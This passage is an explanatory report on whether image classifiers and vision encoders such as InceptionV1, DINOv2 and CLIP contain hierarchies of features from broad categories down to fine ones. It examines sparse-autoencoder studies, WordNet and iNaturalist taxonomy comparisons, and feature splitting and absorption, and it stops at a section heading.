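# Feature hierarchies in image classifiers: how broad categories such as plants, animals and objects split into finer features

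## What a feature hierarchy is, and how features are extracted from a vision model

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each category in a fixed list. To get from the picture to the scores, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can break down into thousands of simpler components called features. Some features respond to a narrow group of images, such as corgis, while others respond to a wider group, such as dogs or animals in general. A feature hierarchy arranges features by generality, with each broad feature above narrower ones that respond to subsets of the same images. A network that contains such a hierarchy might identify a corgi by combining evidence for an animal, a dog and a particular breed. If the network doesn't contain one, the hierarchy researchers find may result from the photographs or the decomposition method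 they used.

### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a grid of colour values. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear step and passes the result to the next layer. An activation vector is the list of numbers a layer computes for part of an image or for the whole image. InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014, is a convolutional network. It applies the same small filters at every position, so each layer produces a grid with one activation vector per position. Vision transformers, the other common design, cut the picture into square patches and keep one activation vector per patch. Many also have an extra vector, the class token, which collects information about the whole picture.

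Near its end a classifier condenses everything into one vector h and computes a score for each class j:

s_j = v_j · h + a_j

Here v_j is a list of weights for that class, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and a_j is a constant. The last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to give the correct label a high probability, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, measures how far that probability falls short of 1. Ordinary training labels don't group the classes, so nothing in them marks a corgi as more similar to a beagle than to a teapot.

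### Why single neurons make poor units

An activation vector can be studied one entry at a time. Each entry corresponds to a neuron, and some neurons respond to one recognisable thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) launched a project to understand InceptionV1 through its neurons and the connections between them. Many neurons were hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things with no apparent relation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

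One proposed cause is superposition. A network may have more properties to represent than it has neurons. It can represent them all by giving each property its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. These directions overlap, so any one neuron takes part in several of them. This works as long as few of the properties are present at once.

Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there are four equally likely classes, A to D, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network is certain of the class when the neuron is on and must guess among three classes when it is off, so the average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the network must always guess between two classes, but the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Their example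 was about predicting words, but image classifiers are usually trained on the same loss. The loss is also the same whichever two classes share the neuron, whether corgi and beagle or corgi and teapot. A neuron that fires for several classes therefore need not represent a broader category that contains them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning replaces neurons with directions. It looks for a large set of directions such that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the stored activation vectors of a larger one while leaving the larger one unchanged. In the plain form that Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used, the SAE encodes an activation vector x into a longer list z and then rebuilds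 x from it:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of z can be exactly zero. W and b are the encoder's weights and constants, D and c the decoder's. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

in which the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second adds up the entries of z, weighted by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ buys fewer and weaker activations at the price of a worse reconstruction.

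A feature is one unit of this dictionary. It has an activation on each image, z_i, and a direction, d_i, which is the i-th column of D. Written out, the decoder makes the activation vector a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The dictionary normally has many more features than x has entries. Olson and colleagues used 12,288 features, eight for each entry of x. Recovering that many feature values from so few entries is feasible only because nearly all the values are zero.

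A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and fixes the number of active features. It computes Wx + b, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term. The idea goes back to k-sparse autoencoders, which Makhzani and Frey applied to images in 2013, as Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. The choice matters for hierarchies because each time a broad feature fires in a TopK SAE, it takes up one of the k places instead of adding a penalty to the loss.

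Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers of that classifier. One neuron responded to boundaries between regions, and more strongly when one side had fur. The SAE appeared to split it into a broad feature for boundaries in general and a narrower one for boundaries with fur, both at the same orientation. These layers come long before any that detect something like a dog. Gorton gives this pair as an example and doesn't say how common such pairs are.

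### Reading a feature from its images

An SAE produces numbered units without names. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run a large collection of images through the network and the SAE, record the unit's activation on each, and look at the images or patches with the highest activations. If these all show corgis, researchers call the unit a corgi feature.

Looking only at the images that activate a feature most can be misleading. A unit that responds most strongly to corgis may also respond, more weakly, to all other dogs. It would then be a dog feature, and a researcher who saw only the top images would put it on the wrong level of the hierarchy. Gorton therefore divided each feature's range of activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images from all of them. It also helps to start with a concept and search for a feature that matches it. Stevens and colleagues collected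 pictures of Brazil and found a feature in one model's dictionary that fired on them, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps, so they concluded that it did not reliably detect Brazil.

When images are labelled, a shortcut is to list the classes on which a feature fires and check whether they form a known group. Most taxonomy comparisons use this method, so any problems with the labels also affect their results.

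### Categories, parts and one corgi

In this report, "hierarchy" means an ordering of categories by generality, in which a corgi is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. The word also has an older meaning in this field, a hierarchy of parts. In the standard account of vision networks, early layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into textures and shapes, and still later layers combine those into eyes, wheels and whole objects.

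The two relations are easy to confuse in data. Almost every photograph of a car also shows a wheel, so the images that activate a car feature will mostly lie within those that activate a wheel feature. A rule that looked only for one set of images inside another would make "wheel" the parent of "car". The standard image collection contains both relations among its classes. When Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled part of it in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they had to treat the two relations differently. An agaric automatically received the label "mushroom" as well, while a space bar and the keyboard around it each needed a separate label.

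Now take one photograph of a corgi, with activation vector x at some late layer. A dictionary can account for it with a single active feature, in a flat code:

x ≈ c + z · d_corgi

It can also use three, in a hierarchical code:

x ≈ c + z₁ · d_animal + z₂ · d_dog + z₃ · d′_corgi

In the second line d′_corgi holds only what sets corgis apart from other dogs. Both sums can give exactly the same vector, because the flat direction may simply be the other three added together. The reconstruction error on this image cannot tell the codes apart, and the pressure for sparsity favours the shorter one. (That pressure is behind feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one, and feature absorption, in which a broad feature fails to fire where a narrow one has taken over its role.)

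A corgi and a beagle share two active features in the hierarchical code but none in the flat code, where only the angle between d_corgi and d_beagle reflects their similarity. A network could therefore place all dogs close together and still yield a dictionary with no dog feature.

The codes also suggest different accounts of how the network reaches an answer. If x is the final vector h, then each feature adds z_i(v_j · d_i) to the score of class j. A dog feature could raise the scores of all breeds, and a corgi feature could raise the corgi score above the rest. A flat corgi feature would do both. The sum is this simple only at the last layer. A feature in an earlier layer affects the scores through further nonlinear steps, so researchers have to measure its effect by changing the feature and observing the output.

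### ImageNet and WordNet

Nearly all the studies use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose categories come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. WordNet groups synonyms into "synsets" and links each synset to more general ones above it. Olson and colleagues give the example of Pembroke corgi, which falls under corgi, which falls under dog. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of a yearly competition picked 1,000 synsets so that none was an ancestor of another. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. "ImageNet" usually refers to that version, which has about 1.28 million training images.

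Researchers can use the tree above the classes to produce broad labels without extra annotation. For instance, *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses 55 general concepts, such as plant, tool and vehicle, and labels each image with all the concepts its class descends from.

But the branches are very uneven. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, counted the classes below each WordNet node and found 522 artefacts and 410 organisms, of which 398 are animals. In the class list, the other twelve organisms are seven fungi, three kinds of people (ballplayer, groom and scuba diver) and two plants (the daisy and the yellow lady's slipper, an orchid).

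| Group | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|
| Artefacts | 522 |
| Animals | 398 (118 of them dogs) |
| Fruits, vegetables, seeds and the like | 28 |
| Fungi under "organism" | 7 |
| People | 3 |
| Plants | 2 |
| Everything else (dishes, landscapes, signs) | 40 |

The shortage of plant classes is partly deliberate. In a note above the 2011 class list, ImageNet's organisers explained that they had removed synsets under the plant subtree, among others, because they were unsuitable for the competition's detection task. The 28 classes of produce do not make up for the shortage, since WordNet places broccoli and bananas outside "organism". A feature that fired on all vegetation would score as scattered on a WordNet-based measure, because daisies and cauliflowers are in different branches. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from ImageNet about how "animal" divides, but almost nothing about how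 "plant" does.

Even in its crowded branches, the WordNet tree is an imperfect standard. *BREEDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks that starts from the same tree, describes it as grouping things by meaning rather than appearance. Volkov and colleagues tried to group the classes by their WordNet parents, but often got incoherent groups and had to revise them by hand. Agarics are again an example, since WordNet counts "agaric" as an organism but keeps the class "mushroom" outside that branch, though the photographs show the same sort of thing.

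Some labels are also wrong or incomplete. Volkov and colleagues judged that about 12% of the original labels in the 50,000-image validation set were wrong, and found objects from several classes in a third of the images. If a sofa feature fires on an image of a corgi lying on a sofa, it is recorded as firing on "corgi" because that is the image's label.

### Classifiers and encoders

The networks in this literature are either classifiers or vision encoders. The standard versions of InceptionV1, ResNet and ConvNeXt are classifiers, trained to assign images to ImageNet's classes, and their last layer outputs class scores. CLIP and DINOv2 are vision encoders, which turn an image into activation vectors for other programs to use. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone. Neither has a built-in list of classes, so researchers usually train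 another layer on top of DINOv2 to classify images.

Much of the evidence on feature hierarchies comes from encoders and applies only partly to classifiers. A dog feature in DINOv2 is evidence that a network can learn to represent dogs as a group without labels. It doesn't show whether a network trained to name breeds has such a feature, or whether the feature affects which breed the network names.

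### Data, network or dictionary

When a set of features forms a tree, the tree could have come from any of three sources. The first is the data. Dogs look like one another, so almost any method that sorts pictures by appearance will put many of them together. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, found that the classes a classifier confuses with one another fall into groups that match those in the WordNet hierarchy, although the classifiers had not used that hierarchy in training. Similarity between the pictures would be enough to explain this.

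The broad categories a network learns may depend on how it was trained. Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 and found a CLIP feature that responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 feature did not respond reliably to the same images. The crash images have little in common visually, so CLIP probably learned the category "crash" from the captions in its training data. This evidence is only suggestive, because the features were hand-picked and the two encoders were also trained on different images.

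Alternatively, the hierarchy may come from the dictionary rather than the network. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features are more than that. Olson and colleagues warn that the sparsity constraint can introduce artefacts. In Gorton's work, changing the strength of this constraint changed the features. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the SAE described it with three features: one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the double feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. The double feature weakened and the two single ones grew, although the network and photographs were the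 same.

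## Comparing learned features with a human taxonomy

If a vision model's features form a hierarchy like the one people use, its dictionary should contain a feature that fires on every kind of dog and on nothing else, with similar features for birds and vehicles. Researchers can check this against an existing tree, such as WordNet for ImageNet's classes or the biological classification for species. Few have done so, and the most detailed results come from vision encoders rather than classifiers. Those results include features that cover every member of a small group, such as whales, but no feature has been reported for a group as broad as "animal".

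### Two measures of fit

Olson and colleagues compared features with WordNet by means of two numbers. Both start from C, the set of ImageNet classes on which a feature fires. The next step is to find the lowest common hypernym, h, which is the smallest WordNet category that contains every class in C. (A hypernym is a more general term, as "dog" is for "corgi".) If L(h) is the set of all ImageNet classes below h, then

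height = (1/|C|) · Σ dist(c, h), summed over the classes c in C

coverage = |C| / |L(h)|

where the bars mean "number of members" and dist counts the steps up the tree. Height indicates how general the category is. Coverage, which Olson and colleagues call ontological coverage, is the share of the category's classes on which the feature fires.

If a feature fires on ImageNet's two corgi classes, Pembroke and Cardigan, the smallest category containing both is "corgi". That category is one step up, so the feature's height is 1, and its coverage is 2/2, or 1. If the feature fires on Pembroke corgis and beagles instead, the smallest category is "dog", which has 118 classes, and coverage drops to 2/118, or about 0.02. A true dog feature would fire on all 118 classes, giving it a coverage of 1 and a greater height than the corgi feature.

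Neither number means much alone. A feature that fires on a single class automatically has a coverage of 1, while one stray class can greatly reduce the coverage of a good broad feature. If the dog feature also fires on teapots, the smallest category that contains both dogs and teapots also contains every other organism and artefact in ImageNet, at least 932 classes, so coverage falls from 1 to 0.13 or less. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It matters in practice because many ImageNet photographs have wrong labels or show several things at once.

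The result also depends on when a feature counts as firing on a class, and Olson and colleagues don't give their rule. It is presumably stricter than "above zero on at least one image", because the group later reported that none of DINOv2's own neurons had a coverage above 0.75. Those neurons are rarely zero, and a typical one is positive on some images of nearly every class. Under the loose rule it would fire on nearly all 1,000 classes, so its lowest common hypernym would be the root of the tree and its coverage would be close to 1. A strict rule, however, excludes weaker activations and so makes features look narrower.

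### Whales, warships and seven birds

Olson and colleagues trained an SAE with 12,288 features at each of DINOv2's 40 layers, using the class token, the model's summary of the image. They also trained a linear classifier at each layer to measure how well the image's class could be predicted from the token.

In the early layers, the vision transformer's class token showed almost nothing about the image. Linear classifiers failed on it, while the SAEs easily reconstructed its vectors with hardly any active features. This makes sense because the class token starts as the same vector for every image and only gradually collects information from the patches. Olson and colleagues therefore reported taxonomy scores for four later layers, 24, 28, 32 and 36.

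At layer 24 most features fired either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. Olson and colleagues single out one exception, a feature that fired on seven bird species and had a coverage of 0.119. Seven divided by 0.119 is about 59, the number of bird classes in ImageNet, so the lowest common hypernym must be "bird". The seven species can't all belong to a narrower WordNet group, such as parrots, because that group would then be the lowest common hypernym. The feature may well respond to a visual trait they share, such as a colour or posture, for which WordNet has no category.

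The match was much better at layer 36, where 90 features fired on more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1. The groups they picked out included whales, warships, woodwind instruments and elasmobranchs (sharks and rays). For a coverage of 1, the whale feature must fire on both of ImageNet's whale classes, the killer whale and the grey whale, and on none of the other 998. Since those include sharks, sea lions and container ships, the feature can't simply be detecting open sea. Olson and colleagues also made heat maps of the image regions that contributed to the feature's activation, and these highlighted the whales in their example photographs.

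But 90 features are only 0.7% of the dictionary, and the groups that Olson and colleagues name are small, with two classes for whales and five for sharks and rays, compared with 118 for dogs and 398 for animals. A broad feature is also less likely to reach a coverage of exactly 1. If a feature had a 99% chance of firing on each class in its category, it would fire on every class 98% of the time for a category of two, but only about 2% of the time for all 398 animals. Counting only perfect scores could therefore miss an animal feature that fires on nearly every animal class.

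Hugo Fry's *Towards Multimodal Interpretability* (2024) provides some informal evidence about dogs. Fry trained an SAE on a CLIP vision transformer using ImageNet photographs, and according to a remark on the post's page, the dog features had much higher label entropy than the others. Label entropy measures how mixed the class labels are among the images that activate a feature most. It is zero if all the images have the same label, and about 2.8 if 16 images have 16 different labels. The high values could mean that the SAE had trouble telling breeds apart, as the remark suggests, but they could equally come from features that represent dogs in general. To decide between the two, one would have to know whether a single feature covers most of the 118 breeds or only a few that look alike.

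### Could the matches be luck?

A feature that happens to fire on two related classes gets full coverage fairly easily, so the 90 features need to be compared with chance. The original paper did not make this comparison. The same group made it a few months later in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), which scored three kinds of unit across all 40 layers of DINOv2.

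| Unit | Number scored | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's original neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

SAE features match the human taxonomy about 80 times as often as random directions do, but only roughly one SAE feature in a thousand matches. The total is a little hard to interpret because Olson and colleagues don't state whether they excluded features that fire on a single class.

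In the last two columns, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.75 adds only 114 features. A category with four classes or fewer can't fall in that range, since even one miss in four gives exactly 0.75. These 114 are therefore all the features that cover a larger category almost completely. If the dictionaries contained many broad features that each missed just a few classes, this number should have been larger. The count would exclude broad features that also fire on a class from a distant branch, like the dog feature that fires on teapots, because their coverage would fall far below 0.75.

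Random directions are a fairly weak baseline because they tend to respond to many unrelated classes, so they can almost never match a small group. A fairer test would keep the number of classes each feature fires on but shuffle which classes they are. Olson and colleagues don't report such a test, but we can estimate an upper limit on matches by chance. Each class in a tree can belong to only one complete two-class category, so at most 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs of ImageNet classes form such a category. A random pair therefore has at most a 1 in 999 chance of being one. Even if all 12,288 features at layer 36 fired on two random classes each, about 12 would reach full coverage by chance, compared with the 90 observed. Full coverage of a larger group by chance would be far less likely.

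So luck doesn't explain the matches, but visual similarity might. Killer whales and grey whales look alike, as do different sharks. A feature that detects a large dark body in water could cover both whale classes even if the network doesn't represent whales as a category. Members of WordNet's small groups often look alike, and coverage can't distinguish a category from a shared appearance. The comparison would be more informative for groups whose members look different but belong together in the tree. Olson and colleagues don't break down their results this way.

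### Early layers or late ones

Olson and colleagues contradict themselves about which layers best match the taxonomy. They report as one of their main findings that the number of features with high coverage grows in the later layers, but they write in their discussion that early layers align better. Only the first statement fits their data, because the class token in the early layers holds too little information to match anything. The group's second paper repeats the results for the later layers but not the claim about early ones.

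The trend towards later layers describes only the class token, since the SAEs were not applied to the patch vectors. Those vectors might carry information about birds or whales well before it reaches the class token. In that case, the trend would reflect when DINOv2 combines information into a summary of the image rather than when it computes the categories.

Some of the difference between layers may also come from the SAEs' settings. Olson and colleagues used the same sparsity weight, λ = 10, at every layer. The squared reconstruction error grows faster with the size of the activation vectors than the sparsity penalty does, so the same λ can have a weaker effect in a layer with larger vectors. Training several SAEs per layer with different values of λ would show how much of the difference comes from this setting.

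### Scores for single features don't make a tree

In their second paper, Olson and colleagues introduce "ontology construction" as one of two uses they test for SAEs on image encoders. They conclude that the features recover the encoder's ontological structure. An ontology here is a system of categories with links between them, but they measured how well each individual feature fits an existing WordNet category.

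To construct an ontology, someone would also have to establish which features are parents of which others, and whether parent and child features fire together on the same image, as they do in a hierarchical code. A dictionary could have a perfect whale feature but no feature for mammals or animals, so it would contain one complete group with no levels above it. The whale feature might also stop firing whenever a narrower killer whale feature fires. Depending on the firing rule, it could still have a coverage of 1 as long as it fired on some killer whale images.

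The experiments also don't show how much the dictionary method contributed. For other tests in the same paper, the group trained three types of SAE in three sizes and at a range of sparsity levels. The taxonomy table contains 491,520 SAE features (40 layers times 12,288), so it seems to cover only one size. A bigger dictionary might have produced more complete groups or broken them up, and we can't tell which from the table.

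Another limit is that Olson and colleagues also trained SAEs on CLIP and a ResNet, but didn't score either against WordNet. The missing ResNet score matters most here because the ResNet is the only classifier of the three networks. They found that its features were highly specific to ImageNet and that SAEs reconstructed them very easily, but they don't report whether any of those features corresponded to a group of classes.

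### Kingdoms and families on iNaturalist

ImageNet has too few plant classes to properly test a split between plants and animals, but iNaturalist can be used for this. It is a large collection of photographs of animals, plants and fungi, which are its three kingdoms. Each species has a place in the biological classification, from kingdom through phylum, class, order and family down to species.

In an appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) ran a small test on this collection. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's activation vectors for the photographs. In this type of SAE, the first few features must reconstruct the activation vector without the rest. They arranged the features in nested sets of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536, matching the sizes to the taxonomy's levels from kingdoms to families. If the SAE had reproduced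 the taxonomy, its first three features would have stood for animals, plants and fungi, and each larger set would have added features for narrower groups.

To measure how narrow a feature was, Pach and colleagues took the 16 images that activated it most. For each of the 120 possible pairs, they recorded the depth of the smallest taxonomic group containing both species (1 for a kingdom, 2 for a phylum, 3 for a class, 4 for an order and 5 for a family). The feature's depth is the average over these pairs, so a higher number means the species are more closely related. The table below compares the results with the depth of the rank that each stage would ideally match. The last column shows a second measure, the monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that activate a feature resemble one another.

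| Features | Matching rank | Depth of that rank | Measured depth | Average monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | Kingdom | 1 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| Next 13 | Phylum | 2 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| Next 53 | Class | 3 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| Next 290 | Order | 4 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| Next 1,177 | Family | 5 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Pach and colleagues observe that depth correlates with the level in the nested dictionary, and suggest that the dictionary's hierarchy can align with the human one. The correlation across the five averages is high, at about 0.8, but a straight line through them rises by only a quarter of a rank per level, while a perfect match would rise by about one. The order is also wrong at the top, where the first three features look narrower than the next 13.

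An average depth of 3.33 is hard to reconcile with a division into just three kingdoms. At that depth, two of a feature's strongest images typically belong to the same taxonomic class, such as birds or insects. If an animal feature's top images came from all over the animal kingdom, many pairs would be like a bird and a beetle, which belong to different phyla and share only a kingdom, giving a depth of 1.

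The ideal value in the table is somewhat too strict, though. If an animal feature's top images were half birds and half insects, about half of the pairs would mix the two and have a depth of 1, while the other half would lie within one class and have a depth of at least 3. The average would be 2 or more, even though this is plainly a broad animal feature. For plants it would probably be higher, because most photographs of plants show flowering plants. Pach and colleagues don't work out what depth a real kingdom feature would have in this collection. The published figure is also an average over just three features. If one had a depth of 2 and the other two a depth of 4, the first might still be a good animal feature.

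Using only the top 16 images for each feature is a more serious problem. Suppose a feature fires on every photograph of a plant, but a little more strongly on orchids. With enough orchids in the collection, all of its top 16 images would be orchids. Orchids form a single family, so the feature would have a depth of 5 or more and would look like one of the narrowest in the dictionary. A broader feature fires on more images, so its top 16 are a smaller share of them. The method can therefore understate the breadth of features that might correspond to kingdoms.

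Pach and colleagues recognise the difficulty elsewhere in the paper, where they decide against basing their monosemanticity score on a fixed number of top images because features differ so much in how specialised they are. The score uses every image instead. A separate encoder measures how similar the images in each pair are, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly.

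By this measure, the first three features have the most varied images, and the score rises at every level, as expected in a hierarchy. At the top of the tree, this contradicts the depth measure. But a low score doesn't show that a feature represents a kingdom, since a feature that fired on an arbitrary mixture of birds, mosses and mushrooms would also score low. Researchers could settle this by sampling images from the whole range of a feature's activation, as Gorton did for InceptionV1, and counting how many come from each kingdom.

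The first three features also need not be kingdoms. Training favours whichever three features best reconstruct the activation vectors, and these could just as well indicate whether a photograph is a close-up or has a green background. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) found something similar in an SAE trained on image embeddings. Many of the features with the highest activations concerned image borders, compression artefacts and slight differences in light or shadow, while features for dogs, objects, background scenes and styles ranked lower.

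### No report of a split into plants, animals and objects

None of these dictionary studies reports a top level of plants, animals and objects. Their image collections were poorly suited to finding one, since ImageNet has few plants and iNaturalist has no classes of manufactured objects. A proper test would need a collection with plenty of all three.

Daujotas drew a map of the 1,000 most active features, where they fell into meaningful clusters. The kinds of feature described include dogs, objects, scenes, styles and relationships between objects, which is a mixed list rather than a division into plants, animals and objects. Clusters on a map also aren't levels of a hierarchy, since two dog features can be next to each other without a broader dog feature above them.

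The closest evidence from classifiers concerns how animal features develop from layer to layer. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained TopK SAEs on five successive layers of InceptionV1, mixed4a to mixed4e, to see whether the parallel branches in each layer specialise. The branches have filters of different sizes, and from mixed4b onwards the features in the 5 × 5 branch were mainly related to animals. In mixed4b, they responded to animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left. Mixed4c had some of these features and some more general animal features, and the features in mixed4d and mixed4e were specific to particular kinds of animal, including kinds of dog.

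Bozoukov also traced connections between individual features by removing the activation vector most closely related to a feature, finding the vector in the next layer that changed most, and matching that vector to a feature by the angle between them. In the example given, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b lead to a single animal feature in mixed4c, which leads to three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs.

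It's unclear whether this chain shows a broad category dividing into finer ones inside a real classifier. Bozoukov describes the middle feature in one place as responding to animal faces and in another as responding to animals near the bottom of the picture. Two of its three successors respond to legs, which are parts of a dog rather than kinds of dog, so the chain mixes the part hierarchy with the category hierarchy. The chain is also a single chosen example. Bozoukov doesn't report how many animal features lead to dog features and didn't compare any of them with WordNet.

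In Bozoukov's two-dimensional maps of the features' directions, made with UMAP, the animal features form a ring around all the others in both mixed4b and mixed4c. The maps separate animals from everything else, but they don't separate plants from objects. The ring shape itself is weak evidence of how the features are arranged, because UMAP preserves which points are close neighbours better than it preserves the overall layout.

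The layers closest to the class scores would be a more natural place to look for complete categories. In separate work from 2024, Gorton applied SAEs to mixed5b, the last of these blocks. Bozoukov cites that work for showing that SAEs can extract interpretable features from polysemantic neurons in mixed5b, and for a circuit connecting mixed5a to mixed5b. Bozoukov doesn't mention any grouping of the features into plants, animals and objects.

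## Why sparse dictionaries split broad categories

Olson and colleagues found features for whales and warships in an image encoder but reported none for animals in general. The lack of a reported animal feature doesn't count against a hierarchy in the network, because SAEs often fail to recover broad categories that a network represents. When one category lies inside another, the sparsity term in the training loss favours dictionaries in which the broad feature has gaps or disappears, even if the network represents both levels.

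### Feature splitting in a language model

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023, in a small language model. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer and looked for features that fired on base64, a format that writes binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 features had one, which seemed to fire on all base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that encoded readable text. Together, the three fired on roughly the same text as the single feature. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

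The split features also differed in their effect on the model's output. A broad feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of general continuations such as "theorem" and "denominator", while a narrower one for machine learning raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". But the features didn't form a strict tree, because some features in a larger dictionary combined parts of several features in a smaller one.

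Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of narrow features, and that a dictionary too small to hold them all returns broader features that respond to about the same inputs. On this account, the single base64 feature summarized the narrower ones and did not exist alongside them in the network. If a broad feature disappeared from a larger dictionary, that would then suggest the network never had it, but later work on the mathematics of dictionary learning undermines this inference.

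Making the same comparison in a vision model would mean tracing a dog feature from a small dictionary into larger ones. The taxonomy scores of Olson and colleagues can't be used for this, because they seem to cover only one dictionary size.

### How a dog feature absorbs an animal feature

A small calculation shows why a broad feature can develop gaps. Let a and d be perpendicular unit vectors, where a represents "animal" and d represents whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. Suppose the network represents a dog as a + d and any other animal as a, and that dogs appear in 20% of the animal images in a large, varied collection. The calculation covers only the animal images and omits the decoder's constant c.

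The dictionary {a, d} matches the network exactly, and both of its features are active on a dog. An alternative is {a, m}, where m = (a + d)/√2. Dividing by √2 gives m a length of 1. SAE training commonly requires this because an SAE could otherwise shrink its activations by lengthening its directions. This dictionary represents a dog as √2 · m, with only one active feature.

| | {a, d} | {a, m} |
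|---|---|---|
| Active features on a dog | 2 | 1 |
| Active features on another animal | 1 | 1 |
| Mean number of active features | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Sum of activations on a dog | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Mean sum of activations (the L1 cost) | 1.2 | 0.8 + 0.2 · √2 ≈ 1.08 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every image perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term, which is lower for {a, m}. In that dictionary, the animal feature fires on every animal except dogs. The encoder can exclude dogs by using the weights a − d. The dot product of these weights with the image vector is a · a = 1 for any other animal, so the feature fires, and a · a − d · d = 0 for a dog, so it does not. The feature's decoder direction is still a, so a researcher who checked only the direction would not notice that the feature misses dogs.

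Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and proved that an SAE can develop it gradually. They considered a family of dictionaries in which the child's direction contains a share δ of the parent's, from none (δ = 0) to all of it (δ = 1). On images of the child, the parent's activation is 1 − δ. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the L1 penalty falls steadily as δ grows, provided the child sometimes occurs. Their proof lets the child's direction grow longer than 1, but the result also holds for directions of length 1. In that case, the activations on a dog add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to √2 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Training can therefore move from the correct dictionary to the one with the gap without the loss rising along the way.

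A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but its limit of k active features similarly favors representing a dog with one feature instead of two, because the SAE can then use another active feature for something else in the picture. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK SAEs.

They also tested the idea on artificial data made from four known, perpendicular features. When the four occurred independently, a small SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then made one feature (the child) occur only together with another (the parent). The SAE's parent feature stopped activating whenever the child was present, and the SAE's direction for the child became a mixture of the two. The SAE still recovered the two independent features correctly.

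Absorption is less complete when the data are less regular. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the SAE's parent feature typically fired alongside the child at about a fifth of its normal strength. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent feature fired at about two thirds of its normal strength when both were present. Chanin and colleagues call this weakening partial absorption. The choice of firing threshold matters here because a high threshold would count a weakened parent feature as missing.

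### What the network still represents

The gap in the calculation comes from the dictionary, because the network's vector for a dog contains the full vector a. Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, when they studied how it names a word's first letter. One SAE feature fired on most words that start with S but not on "short". The model could still spell "short", and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activation vectors) could correctly classify it as starting with S.

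A different feature fired on "short". Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation vector. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the broad property on "short", even though the dictionary's broad feature did not fire on that word.

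They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. They consider their count an underimate because it excludes parents that fire weakly and cases in which several children share the parent's role. They studied first letters rather than animals in photographs, but the calculation requires only that one property always accompanies another.

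### One feature for every species

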